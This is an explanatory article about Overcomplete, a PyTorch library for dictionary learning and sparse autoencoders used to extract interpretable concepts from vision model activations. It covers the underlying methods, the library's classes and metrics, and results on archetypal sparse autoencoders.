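# Overcomplete: a PyTorch library for dictionary learning on vision models

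## What Overcomplete is and the problem it addresses

Overcomplete is an open-source Python library for studying what computer vision models have learned. Internally, these models represent an image as long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. The library breaks these lists down into recurring components, called concepts, which people can inspect by looking at the images, or parts of images, in which each concept is strong. One concept might respond to animals' ears, for example, and another to striped fabric. Thomas Fel wrote the library as a research fellow at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. The institute supported the work and hosts the code. The library runs on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks.

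Overcomplete is a library for interpretability, the effort to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Early interpretability work on vision models relied mainly on attribution methods, which produce heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) points out that these heat maps show where the influential parts are, but not what the model detected there. For example, a bright patch over a rabbit's head could mean that the model detects ears or that it detects fur. Concept extraction tries to identify what the model detected.

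### Origin and status

Fel first released the package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, as a *Personal toolbox for experimenting with Overcomplete Dictionnary Learning (or SAE)*. That version, 0.0.0, was a 5.1-kilobyte file. Version 0.0.1 was out by June 2024. By version 0.0.2, the package had grown to 29 kilobytes and had its current description as a compact research library for vision models, but the example code on its PyPI page was still unfinished, ending with the word "todo".

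The code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Its following is small. Around September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, counted 676 downloads in a month, 71 stars on GitHub and three forks (copies that other programmers had made to work on). Judging by the credits, Fel wrote the library alone. The Kempner Institute's documentation lists him as the only author, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of concept extraction in vision models, cites the code under his name alone. The documentation still gives his Harvard post, but when the Kempner Institute interviewed him for *A Beautiful Puzzle*, he had been there almost two years and was about to leave for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

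In the documentation, Fel emphasizes experimentation and recommends other packages, such as SAE Lens and EleutherAI's Sparsify, for work on language models. The documentation also lists three 2025 papers that used the library. Fel co-authored all three, so much of the evidence about these methods comes from the people who developed them.

### Activations, tokens and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and produces a new vector of numbers, called an activation, for the input or for one part of it. A vision transformer, the most common design for large vision models, cuts the picture into small square patches, called tokens, and computes a separate activation for each one at every layer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 14 pixels wide, has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. If each activation holds 768 numbers, one layer turns one image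 into a table of 256 rows and 768 columns. Fel and colleagues trained on up to 250 million tokens in each pass through their data, or about a million images at 256 tokens each. Because each token has a place in the picture, a researcher can see where a concept occurs.

Activations are often hard to interpret one number at a time. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron, and one could look for what the patches that activate it most have in common. But those patches can show unrelated things. In Inception v1, an early image classifier, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs.

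The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and unrelated concepts overlap. Under this explanation, each concept is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons, and finding the concepts means looking for more directions than the space has dimensions. Such a set of directions is called overcomplete, which is where the library gets its name.

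That diagnosis is now disputed. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) traces most of the disorder in Inception v1 to faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked only at language models, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing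 a language model as the learned directions meant to replace them.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, supports the essay with measurements on one language model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that this figure comes from a single model, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open language models, and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

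The question is still open for the models that people study with Overcomplete. Cammarata's evidence on vision centres on Inception v1 and improved versions of it. The library also accepts activations from any point in a network, including points where the individual values are not neuron outputs in the sense used in these studies. The new work does weaken the assumption that a learned set of directions is unavoidable. Where neurons are readable, such a set is useful only if it describes the model more briefly or more clearly than the neurons do.

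### Concept extraction as one problem

The search for directions has a standard mathematical form, dictionary learning. Stack n activations of d numbers each into a matrix A, one activation per row, and look for two matrices Z and D whose product comes close to it:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D

The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZD. The dictionary D has k rows of d numbers, and each row is an atom, one direction in the space of activations. Z has n rows of k numbers, and each row is the code of one activation, a list of weights for how much of each atom the activation contains. Multiplying a code by D adds up the atoms with those weights to give the activation's reconstruction. A code is sparse when most of its weights are zero. The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, a page of the library's documentation,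 uses this layout, while Fel and colleagues write the product as ZDᵀ, with atoms as columns.

An atom represents a concept only once someone looks at the patches whose codes give that atom a large weight and judges what they have in common, because the formula does not refer to meaning.

Fel and others first described concept extraction as dictionary learning in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023). They showed that three existing methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, all use dictionary learning for their extraction step. Each method takes images of a single class, extracts concepts from their activations and scores how much each concept matters to the classifier's decision. *Archetypal SAE* uses the same formula and extends it to sparse autoencoders.

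Without added constraints, the formula has too many solutions. If there are at least as many atoms as dimensions, one can use the coordinate axes as atoms and copy each activation into its code. The error is then zero, but the "concepts" are just the original coordinates. Any solution also yields infinitely many others, because (ZM⁻¹)(MD) = ZD for every invertible matrix M. The concepts a method finds therefore depend on the constraints it adds.

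| Method | Constraint | Used for concepts in |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | each code has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | atoms have length one and stand at right angles | ICE |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative numbers in Z or D | CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | a neural network computes Z from A, with at most K non-zero weights per code | SAEs |

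K-means assigns each activation a single atom, so it sorts activations into clusters, and the best atom for a cluster is the average of its members. A patch that shows a wheel on grass has to go into one cluster. PCA lets atoms combine, but its atoms must be orthogonal, and d dimensions allow at most d orthogonal directions, so its dictionary is never overcomplete. Its codes also generally use every atom. The weights can be positive or negative, which makes a code hard to read because a large amount of one atom may only cancel part of another.

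NMF rules out such cancelling. Its atoms can only add to one another, so they tend to behave like parts of a whole. However, NMF requires that A contain no negative numbers. This is true directly after a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not at many other points in a network. For their comparisons, Fel and colleagues used two variants, semi-NMF and convex-NMF, that accept activations of either sign.

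A sparse autoencoder differs from all of these in how it arrives at the codes. The older methods solve an optimisation problem for them, usually in many steps. An SAE learns a function, the encoder, that turns an activation into its code, typically in one step:

Z = σ(AW + b)

Here W and b are weights that the SAE learns, and σ is a function that sets some results to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying σ's output by D. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together by gradient descent on small batches, so the method can handle hundreds of millions of tokens. On four vision models (ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT), Fel and colleagues found that SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than semi-NMF and convex-NMF at equal sparsity. However, training an SAE a second time can produce a markedly different dictionary.

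### Why more atoms call for more constraints

Two dimensions are enough to show what changes once a dictionary is overcomplete. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and the activation (1.6, 0.8). There are two simple ways to build it:

1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 0.8)

1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The codes are (1.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and both reconstructions are exact. Suppose the atoms stand for fur, whiskers and a cat's face. A researcher using the first code would report that the patch contains fur and whiskers, while one using the second would report fur and a cat's face. There are infinitely many other exact codes between these two, given by (1.6 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.8t, t) for t between 0 and 1. With only the first two atoms, there would be just one exact code.

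Some familiar constraints do not single out one code. Requiring non-negative weights excludes none of these codes, and the two simple codes tie on the number of non-zero weights, with two each. A limit of one atom also leaves a tie, because the first and third atoms, each at its best weight of 1.6, give the same squared error of 0.64. Penalising the sum of the weights, as the earliest SAEs did, favours the second code, whose weights sum to 2 rather than 2.4. Minimising the sum of the squared weights instead gives (1.12, 0.16, 0.8), which uses all three atoms and so is not sparse. The description of the patch therefore depends on a rule the researcher chose, and the reconstruction error cannot show whether that rule was a good one.

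The third atom also doesn't let the dictionary rebuild any new points. With non-negative weights, the points a dictionary can rebuild form a cone, a shape that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses to compare concept extraction methods. The third atom, (0.6, 0.8), already lies inside the cone of the other two. However, rebuilding an activation that points along (0.6, 0.8) takes two atoms without the third and only one with it, so the larger dictionary gives sparser codes overall if such activations are common.

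The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains the same benefit through subspaces. It treats an overcomplete dictionary as a richer mixture of low-dimensional subspaces, with more distinct ways for the data to vary. Any ten atoms span a subspace of at most ten dimensions, and each different set of ten gives another. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten atoms from 768, and about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten from 16,000, the number in the example on the front page of Overcomplete's documentation.

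Enlarging the dictionary eventually stops improving it. If the dictionary had one atom for every activation in the data, each code would need only one non-zero weight and the error would be zero, but the dictionary would just copy the data without isolating any recurring patterns.

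## How the library is built and used

Every method in Overcomplete accepts the same matrix of activations, so researchers can try several sets of constraints on the same data. This is useful because the description of a patch depends on the constraints they pick.

### From activations to a picture

The example on the front page of the Kempner Institute's *Overcomplete* documentation starts with a matrix of N rows and d columns, filled with random numbers in place of a vision model's activations. The class `TopKSAE` creates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,000 atoms and at most ten non-zero values per code. A PyTorch data loader supplies 1,024 rows at a time, and Adam, a common form of gradient descent, adjusts the SAE's parameters. The user writes a loss function, `criterion`, and passes it to `train_sae` with the SAE, data loader and optimizer. `train_sae` goes through the data 20 times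 and returns a log.

The loss function receives the activations, their reconstructions, the pre-codes, the codes and the dictionary. Pre-codes are the encoder's raw scores, one per atom, before it sets most of them to zero. The example returns the mean squared difference between the activations and their reconstructions. A user can add terms that use the other three inputs, such as a penalty on large codes, without changing the training loop.

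After training, the user encodes the tokens of some images and arranges the codes by the tokens' positions in each image. An image with 256 tokens gives a table of 256 rows and 16,000 columns, which reshapes into a 16 × 16 grid for each concept. Each grid is a heatmap of where that concept is strong. A plotting function takes the images, the heatmaps and a concept's index, and overlays that concept's heatmaps on the images where it is strongest. The heatmaps can take up a lot of memory. The documentation's plotting example has 100 images, 14 × 14 grids and 10,000 concepts, which makes 196 million numbers, or 784 megabytes at four bytes each.

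All the SAE classes share four methods, which the Kempner Institute's *Vanilla SAE* page sets out:

- `encode` turns activations into pre-codes and codes.
- `decode` multiplies codes by the dictionary to rebuild the activations.
- `forward` does both and returns the pre-codes, codes and reconstructions.
- `get_dictionary` returns the atoms, one per row.

Because `train_sae` relies only on this shared behaviour, a user can change the type of SAE by changing the line that creates it. The `encoder_module` setting accepts the name of a built-in encoder or any PyTorch module the user has written, and `dictionary_params` controls how the library scales the atoms. A user can also replace the dictionary after creating the SAE, as the Kempner Institute's *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary* page does with a single assignment. The library has ready-made classes for the common combinations. `RATopKSAE` and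 `RAJumpSAE` pair the relaxed archetypal dictionary with two of the encoders below, and `MpSAE` encodes by matching pursuit.

The documentation describes the default encoder in two different ways. The introduction to the vanilla SAE describes a linear layer followed by ReLU, while the settings list on the same page describes a linear layer with batch normalisation, which rescales each score using the average and spread of the current batch. During training, batch normalisation would make each pre-code depend on the rest of the batch. In normal use after training, the difference between the two versions mostly disappears, because batch normalisation applies a fixed scale and shift that could be folded into W and b.

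### Four ways to make a code sparse

A linear encoder maps an activation a to the pre-codes p = aW + b, with one number p_j for each atom j. The four basic SAE classes differ in how they turn p into the code z. The table shows each rule applied to a batch of two activations, A with pre-codes (5, 4, 3, 0) and B with pre-codes (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0).

| Encoder | Rule for z_j | Code of A | Code of B |
|---|---|---|---|
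| Vanilla | max(0, p_j) | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, two per activation | max(0, p_j) if p_j is among the 2 largest for that activation, otherwise 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, four per batch | max(0, p_j) if p_j is among the 4 largest in the batch, otherwise 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every θ_j = 0.4 | p_j if p_j > θ_j, otherwise 0 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

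The vanilla rule removes negative scores but puts no limit on how many positive ones remain. Sparsity has to come from the loss, usually as a penalty on the sum of the weights:

‖a − zD‖² + λ Σ z_j

The front page's squared-error loss therefore does not push a vanilla SAE towards sparse codes. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) point out in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparsity penalty also shrinks the weights that should be there, which harms reconstruction. Training can also lower the penalty without making the codes sparser, by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the weights in proportion. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents this.

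TopK needs no penalty because the user sets the number of non-zero weights directly. It is worth choosing this number rather than relying on the default, which can be too high to give a sparse description. According to the Kempner Institute's *TopK SAE* page, the default is a tenth of the number of atoms, so an SAE with 16,000 atoms would keep up to 1,600 weights to describe an activation of perhaps 768 numbers.

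TopK also gives every activation the same number of weights, whether the patch shows a crowded street or blank sky. BatchTopK shares one total across the batch. In the table, it drops B's 0.5 and keeps A's 3, which helps if large pre-codes matter more for the reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At an average of 32 weights per activation, it rebuilt the activations of both models more accurately than TopK. On GPT-2 Small, some activations used a single atom and others more than 80. On Gemma, BatchTopK also rebuilt activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but when the reconstructions were put back into the model, BatchTopK's did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, 16 weights. The researchers did not test vision models or measure whether people could interpret the atoms.

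With a shared allowance, an image's code would depend on the other images in its batch, which is a problem after training. BatchTopK solves this by estimating a fixed threshold during training from the smallest weight that survives in each batch. In the table's batch, that weight is 1. Overcomplete keeps a running average of this threshold and applies it once the user switches the SAE to evaluation mode with `eval()`.

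The library's documentation defines the number of weights to keep differently from the original method. Bussmann and colleagues keep n × k weights in a batch of n activations, so k is an average per activation. In the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE* page, `top_k` is the total for the whole batch, and the example sets it to 50. With batches of 1,024, that leaves 50 / 1,024, or about 0.05 weights per activation. At least 974 of the 1,024 activations would have empty codes, and the SAE would rebuild each of them as a vector of zeros. If the class works as documented, a user who wants an average of 50 weights per activation must set `top_k` to 51,200. A user can quickly check which convention an installed version follows by counting the non-zero codes of one batch in training mode.

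JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ_j for each atom. A weight above its threshold passes through unchanged, so JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage caused by the vanilla penalty. Ordinary gradient descent can't learn the thresholds, because moving one slightly usually changes nothing and otherwise switches a weight abruptly on or off. Training therefore replaces the jump with a smooth bump when it computes gradients, so that mainly the pre-codes near a threshold move it. The Kempner Institute's *JumpReLU SAE* page lists eight shapes for the bump, called kernels, and a bandwidth setting for its width, 0.001 by default.

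The original JumpReLU method also penalises the number of non-zero weights, and the user cannot set that number directly, for example to 50. Bussmann and colleagues had to search for suitable penalties, and settled on values between 0.0008 and 0.004 for GPT-2 Small and between 0.001 and 0.02 for Gemma. TopK is therefore easier to start with when comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity.

### The matrix-factorisation classes

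`NMF`, `SemiNMF` and `ConvexNMF` don't require the user to write a loss function. Their `fit` method takes the activations and returns both Z and D. For new activations, `encode` holds D fixed and searches for the codes, using up to 300 iterations by default. It returns the codes without pre-codes, so a script written for an SAE needs small changes to work with these classes.

The Kempner Institute documents four solvers for NMF. Each improves Z with D fixed, then D with Z fixed, and repeats. Hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), the default, works on one atom at a time and usually gives the best reconstruction. Alternating non-negative least squares solves for all of Z or all of D at once. Projected gradient descent takes a step downhill and sets any negative results to zero. Multiplicative updates rescale every entry:

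Z_ij ← Z_ij × (ADᵀ)_ij / (ZDDᵀ)_ij

A ratio above one raises the weight and a ratio below one lowers it. Since A and D contain no negative numbers, the ratio is never negative, and neither is the weight.

The documentation for Semi-NMF, the variant that accepts activations of either sign, conflicts with the paper it cites. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced the method as a softer form of K-means. It replaces the single 1 in each K-means code with any non-negative weights and lets the cluster centres take either sign. In the library's terms, codes are non-negative and atoms can have either sign. The Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* page reverses these constraints, describing codes of either sign and a non-negative dictionary.

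The difference affects how to read a code, because signed codes bring back the cancelling between atoms that NMF rules out. The library's page does not settle which version the class computes. It allows negative numbers in the initial random codes, but it also obtains the initial dictionary by matrix inversion, which fits the original method. In that method, the best dictionary for given codes is

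D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

and nothing keeps its entries from being negative. Ding and colleagues then update the codes by multiplying each one by a square root, so a code that starts non-negative stays non-negative. A user should look for negative entries in both Z and D after fitting, before interpreting either. Size is a further concern. Ding and colleagues treat the matrix inversion as trivial because they have few atoms, but the library's example asks for 10,000, which means inverting a matrix with 100 million entries.

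Convex NMF restricts the atoms instead. It computes them as D = WA, where W has no negative entries, so each atom is a mixture of real activations. If each row of W also sums to one, every atom is a weighted average of activations and lies in their convex hull, the set of all such averages. According to the Kempner Institute's *Convex Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (Convex NMF)* page, the `strict_convex` setting controls this second condition and is off by default. With the setting off, an atom can be longer or shorter than any weighted average of the activations, but it still points in the same direction as one of those averages.

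Ding and colleagues illustrate the restriction's trade-off with seven data points of five numbers each. Convex NMF's atoms were at a distance of 0.08 from the K-means cluster centres, compared with 0.53 for Semi-NMF's, so they were recognisable as typical data points. Convex NMF's reconstruction error was only about 10% higher, at 0.309 against 0.279.

Semi-NMF and Convex NMF can both be solved with multiplicative updates or projected gradient descent, but only projected gradient descent supports a sparsity penalty on the codes. The documentation is inconsistent about which solver is the default for Convex NMF, so it is safer to set it explicitly when using the penalty. Convex NMF also scales badly because the matrix W has one coefficient for every pair of atom and activation, which comes to ten billion coefficients for 10,000 atoms and a million activations.

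### Measuring a dictionary

The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning* page lists about twenty functions. The one for reconstruction that matters most is R², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

R² = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

Here â is the reconstruction of a, and ā is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and using the average for every activation scores 0. The score is hard to interpret without the sparsity, because using more weights per code nearly always raises R². The sparsity functions need some care because the page describes `l0` as the average number of zeros, whereas the L0 norm conventionally counts nonzero entries.

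A dictionary can also contain dead atoms, which no activation uses. `dead_codes` marks them, and its average is their share of the dictionary. Dead atoms tend to stay dead, because an atom whose weight is zero everywhere doesn't contribute to the reconstruction and gets no gradient from it. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* page suggests adding a small term to the loss that raises the pre-codes of any atom unused in the current batch. The original TopK and BatchTopK methods use a more selective remedy, training the dead atoms to reconstruct what the live ones missed so that they move towards something useful.

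With the front page's settings, the suggested term would also affect atoms that aren't dead. A batch of 1,024 activations with ten weights each contains at most 10,240 non-zero weights, so at least 5,760 of the 16,000 atoms must be unused in every batch, and many of these may just be rarely used. For the same reason, `dead_codes` needs a sample much larger than one batch. The suggested loss function takes four arguments and needs a fifth to work with the front page's example.

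Comparing two dictionaries requires matching their atoms, because two training runs can learn the same atoms in a different order. Hungarian matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair each atom of one dictionary with a different atom of the other, minimizing the total distance between paired atoms. For example, suppose one dictionary has atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matching pairs the two copies of (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 1, and pairs (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.6. The average similarity is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the other possible matching.

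That average is the stability of a method when the two dictionaries come from two training runs. `cosine_hungarian_loss` instead returns a distance, which is 0 when the dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their atoms. Dividing the total distance by the number of atoms gives the average per atom. The documentation recommends dividing by the "dimension of the dictionary", which could be misread as the length of each atom.

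### What a heatmap can show

The Kempner Institute's *Visualization Modules* page lists four functions that show the images in which a concept is strongest. They differ in how they mark where the concept appears. `overlay_top_heatmaps`, the recommended one, lays a transparent colour map over each image. `evidence_top_images` uses transparency to leave the most active areas visible, `contour_top_image` outlines them, and `zoom_top_images` crops the image around the most active point.

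Users name a concept from these pictures, which can mislead them. The strongest examples are a small and unusual sample. An atom whose top images all show rabbit ears may respond weakly to many other things, and those weak responses can make up most of its use. If the top images all show both ears and fur, users also can't tell which one the atom responds to. A hot patch may also reflect something elsewhere in the picture, because by the later layers of a vision transformer, each token has taken in information from the rest of the image.

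A heatmap also cannot show that the model uses the concept, because the atom may describe a real pattern in the activations that has no effect on the output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that checking this requires a second, simpler model that computes the output from the concepts. The metrics above cannot check it either, since they compare activations, codes and dictionaries without running the vision model any further.

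*saev* (Stevens, 2025) is a package for training SAEs on vision transformers. In its six-step guide, the software first records activations to disk, trains SAEs and displays the results as pictures. The user then uses the pictures to propose a pattern, builds a dataset that could contradict it and runs the test, with some help from the package's code. The same steps would suit a concept found with Overcomplete.

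saev covers more of the work around the dictionary. It handles the storage of activations, includes a saev web app for browsing features, and has trained SAEs available for people who do not want to train their own. Prisma, another library for vision transformers, also stores activations and trains SAEs, and the Kempner Institute recommends it on Overcomplete's PyPI page. Overcomplete's advantage is the range of dictionary methods it puts side by side. Someone who wants to browse the features of a standard model will get there sooner with saev, while someone who wants to know whether those features depend on the choice of SAE has more to work with in Overcomplete.

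### Why language-model tools use it

Fel recommends other packages for language models, but at least two language-model libraries build on Overcomplete's classes. *Interpreto* (2025), by Poché, Mullor and colleagues, presents a library for explaining language models that offers 15 dictionary-learning options, most of them from Overcomplete. Mi-Crow, a smaller package, uses `TopKSAE` to find concepts in a language model and then change the model's behaviour.

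This works because an SAE takes rows of numbers as input, not images, and its loss compares those rows with their reconstructions. A language model also computes one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). Mi-Crow's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE) API* takes a block of activations arranged by text, position and dimension, and flattens it into a matrix with one row per token. `TopKSAE` then works as it does on image patches. Only the pictures that illustrate each concept need replacing, and Interpreto instead lists the words that activate the concept most.

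Both libraries add a way to connect concepts to the model's output. Interpreto computes how much a small change in each concept would change the output. Mi-Crow lets the user multiply a concept's weight, then decodes the altered code and puts the result back into the running model. This tests whether the concept has an effect, which a heatmap cannot do. The same approach could work on a vision model.

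In the shared interface, `encode` returns both pre-codes and codes, which are easy to confuse. The Interpreto wrapper discards the pre-codes, but the Mi-Crow wrapper saves them in its record of which concepts are active in each token. Pre-codes are computed before TopK removes anything, so the record will list nearly every atom.

According to a comment in the code of Interpreto's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, Overcomplete leaves a BatchTopK SAE in training mode when training ends, which drastically changes what `encode` returns. Interpreto switches it to evaluation mode automatically. If someone uses `BatchTopKSAE` directly and doesn't call `eval()` after training, an image's codes will continue to depend on the other images in the batch.

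## Archetypal sparse autoencoders: making dictionaries repeatable

An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If its atoms represent concepts that the vision model really uses, a different seed should produce much the same dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues found that it often does not. In one example, the second most important concept for images of rabbits had no close counterpart in another run on the same data. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5 or 10% of the data had a similar effect. To address this, they proposed archetypal SAEs, which build every atom from real activations.

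### What a stability of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues score repeatability by stability, the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching. For dictionaries D and D′ with k atoms of length one:

Stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/k) Σ_i D_i · D′_π(i)

Here π ranges over all one-to-one matchings. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, scored around 0.5.

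An average similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms have exact copies and the rest match nothing, in which case a researcher could keep the recurring half. It could also mean that every atom lies at 60 degrees to its partner (a similarity of 0.5), in which case no concept would recur exactly. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues assume that half the atoms recur and half don't. *Archetypal SAEs*, a summary by Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) for the Kempner Institute's website, omits that qualification and describes almost half of the concepts as replaced by completely different ones.

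The published numbers fit neither extreme. The best-matching pair of atoms across TopK runs had a similarity of 0.993, so at least one atom recurs almost exactly, while the rabbit concept had an intermediate similarity of 0.58. Even unrelated atoms would score above zero, because the algorithm selects the best available partners. Among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.12. The distribution of matched similarities would resolve the question, but the paper gives only averages and maxima.

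Evidence from language models suggests that some atoms recur across training runs and others don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 atoms each on the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. When they matched atoms between the two SAEs, the similarities had two peaks, one high and one low. They counted an atom as shared only if both it and its encoder weights had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the same partner, and 42% of atoms met this test. For an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the unshared atoms were interpretable, so a single run misses concepts that another run would find.

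Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each atom reappeared, again using a threshold of 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable atoms damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to compensate for their being active less often.

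The unstable atoms together spanned much the same subspace in every run, like different axes for the same plane, so they were not simply noise. "Completely different" is therefore too strong a description, at least for GPT-2, because an atom can disappear while the region it helped to describe remains covered. *PhysSAE* (2026) found something comparable in networks trained to solve physics equations. The average similarity between runs was only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised causal effects are stayed stable across retrainings of the physics networks.

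### Building atoms from data

An archetypal SAE (A-SAE) keeps an ordinary encoder and changes only the dictionary. Instead of learning the atoms directly, it learns how to mix them from the activations A:

D = WA, where W has no negative entries and each row sums to one

Convex NMF imposes this same constraint in its strict setting, which keeps every atom in the convex hull of the activations. Since the codes Z are also non-negative, every reconstruction ZD = (ZW)A is a non-negative mixture of real activations. An ordinary SAE doesn't constrain its atoms this way, so they can point in directions that have little to do with the data.

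As with Convex NMF, the difficulty is that W is so large. With 3,840 atoms and 250 million tokens, it would hold 960 billion weights. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a much smaller matrix C, whose rows are the centres of 32,000 K-means clusters. This reduces W to about 123 million weights. During training, C stays fixed, and the software sets negative entries of W to zero and divides each row by its sum. K-means worked better than four other ways of choosing the rows of C, such as picking outliers.

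Cluster centres are averages, so they tend to lie inside the cloud of activations and leave its extremes out of reach. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small learned offset to each atom:

D = WC + Λ, where no row of Λ is longer than δ

The paper's formula bounds the squared length of an offset by δ, while its code bounds the length itself. The two bounds agree at δ = 1, but at δ = 0.01 the formula allows offsets ten times longer than the code does.

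A two-dimensional case shows what each part does. Take the centroids (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), whose convex hull is a triangle, and suppose a training step leaves one row of W at (3, 1, −2). Setting the negative entry to zero and dividing by the sum of 4 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the atom is

0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 0.5)

This point lies on an edge of the triangle. Suppose δ = 0.5 and training produces the offset (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The code halves the offset to fit the limit, and the atom becomes (1.5, 0.5) + (0.3, −0.4) = (1.8, 0.1), which is just outside the triangle and about 15 degrees from its original direction. If the centroids were ten times longer, the same δ would limit the turn to less than 2 degrees, so a suitable δ depends on the scale of the activations.

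In Overcomplete, `RATopKSAE` and `RAJumpSAE` take C as `points` and δ as `delta`, which defaults to 1. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* page uses random points in its example but recommends a diverse set such as K-means centroids, which the user has to compute. A third setting, `use_multiplier`, is on by default and scales the dictionary by a learned positive number. A multiplier of 2 would turn (1.5, 0.5) into (3, 1), which is outside the triangle but points the same way, so scaling has no direct effect on stability. When the user switches to evaluation mode, the library merges these parts into one ordinary dictionary.

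### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues trained the autoencoders on activations that DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50 produced from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs. They gave RA-SAE a TopK encoder to match the sparsity of the TopK baseline. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and codes that are 90% zeros. That still allows 200 non-zero weights per activation, compared with ten in the library's front-page example.

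| Method | R² (%) | Stability | Distance from data | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | 83.94 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.52 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.92 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.43 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.48 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 0.999 |
| RA-SAE | 89.34 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 0.973 |

RA-SAE is as stable as the older factorisation methods, and its R² is only 0.18 points lower than TopK's. Distance from data is one minus the average similarity between each atom and its nearest activation, so the constraint almost forces a low value. The vanilla SAE was more stable than TopK, which agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found in language models.

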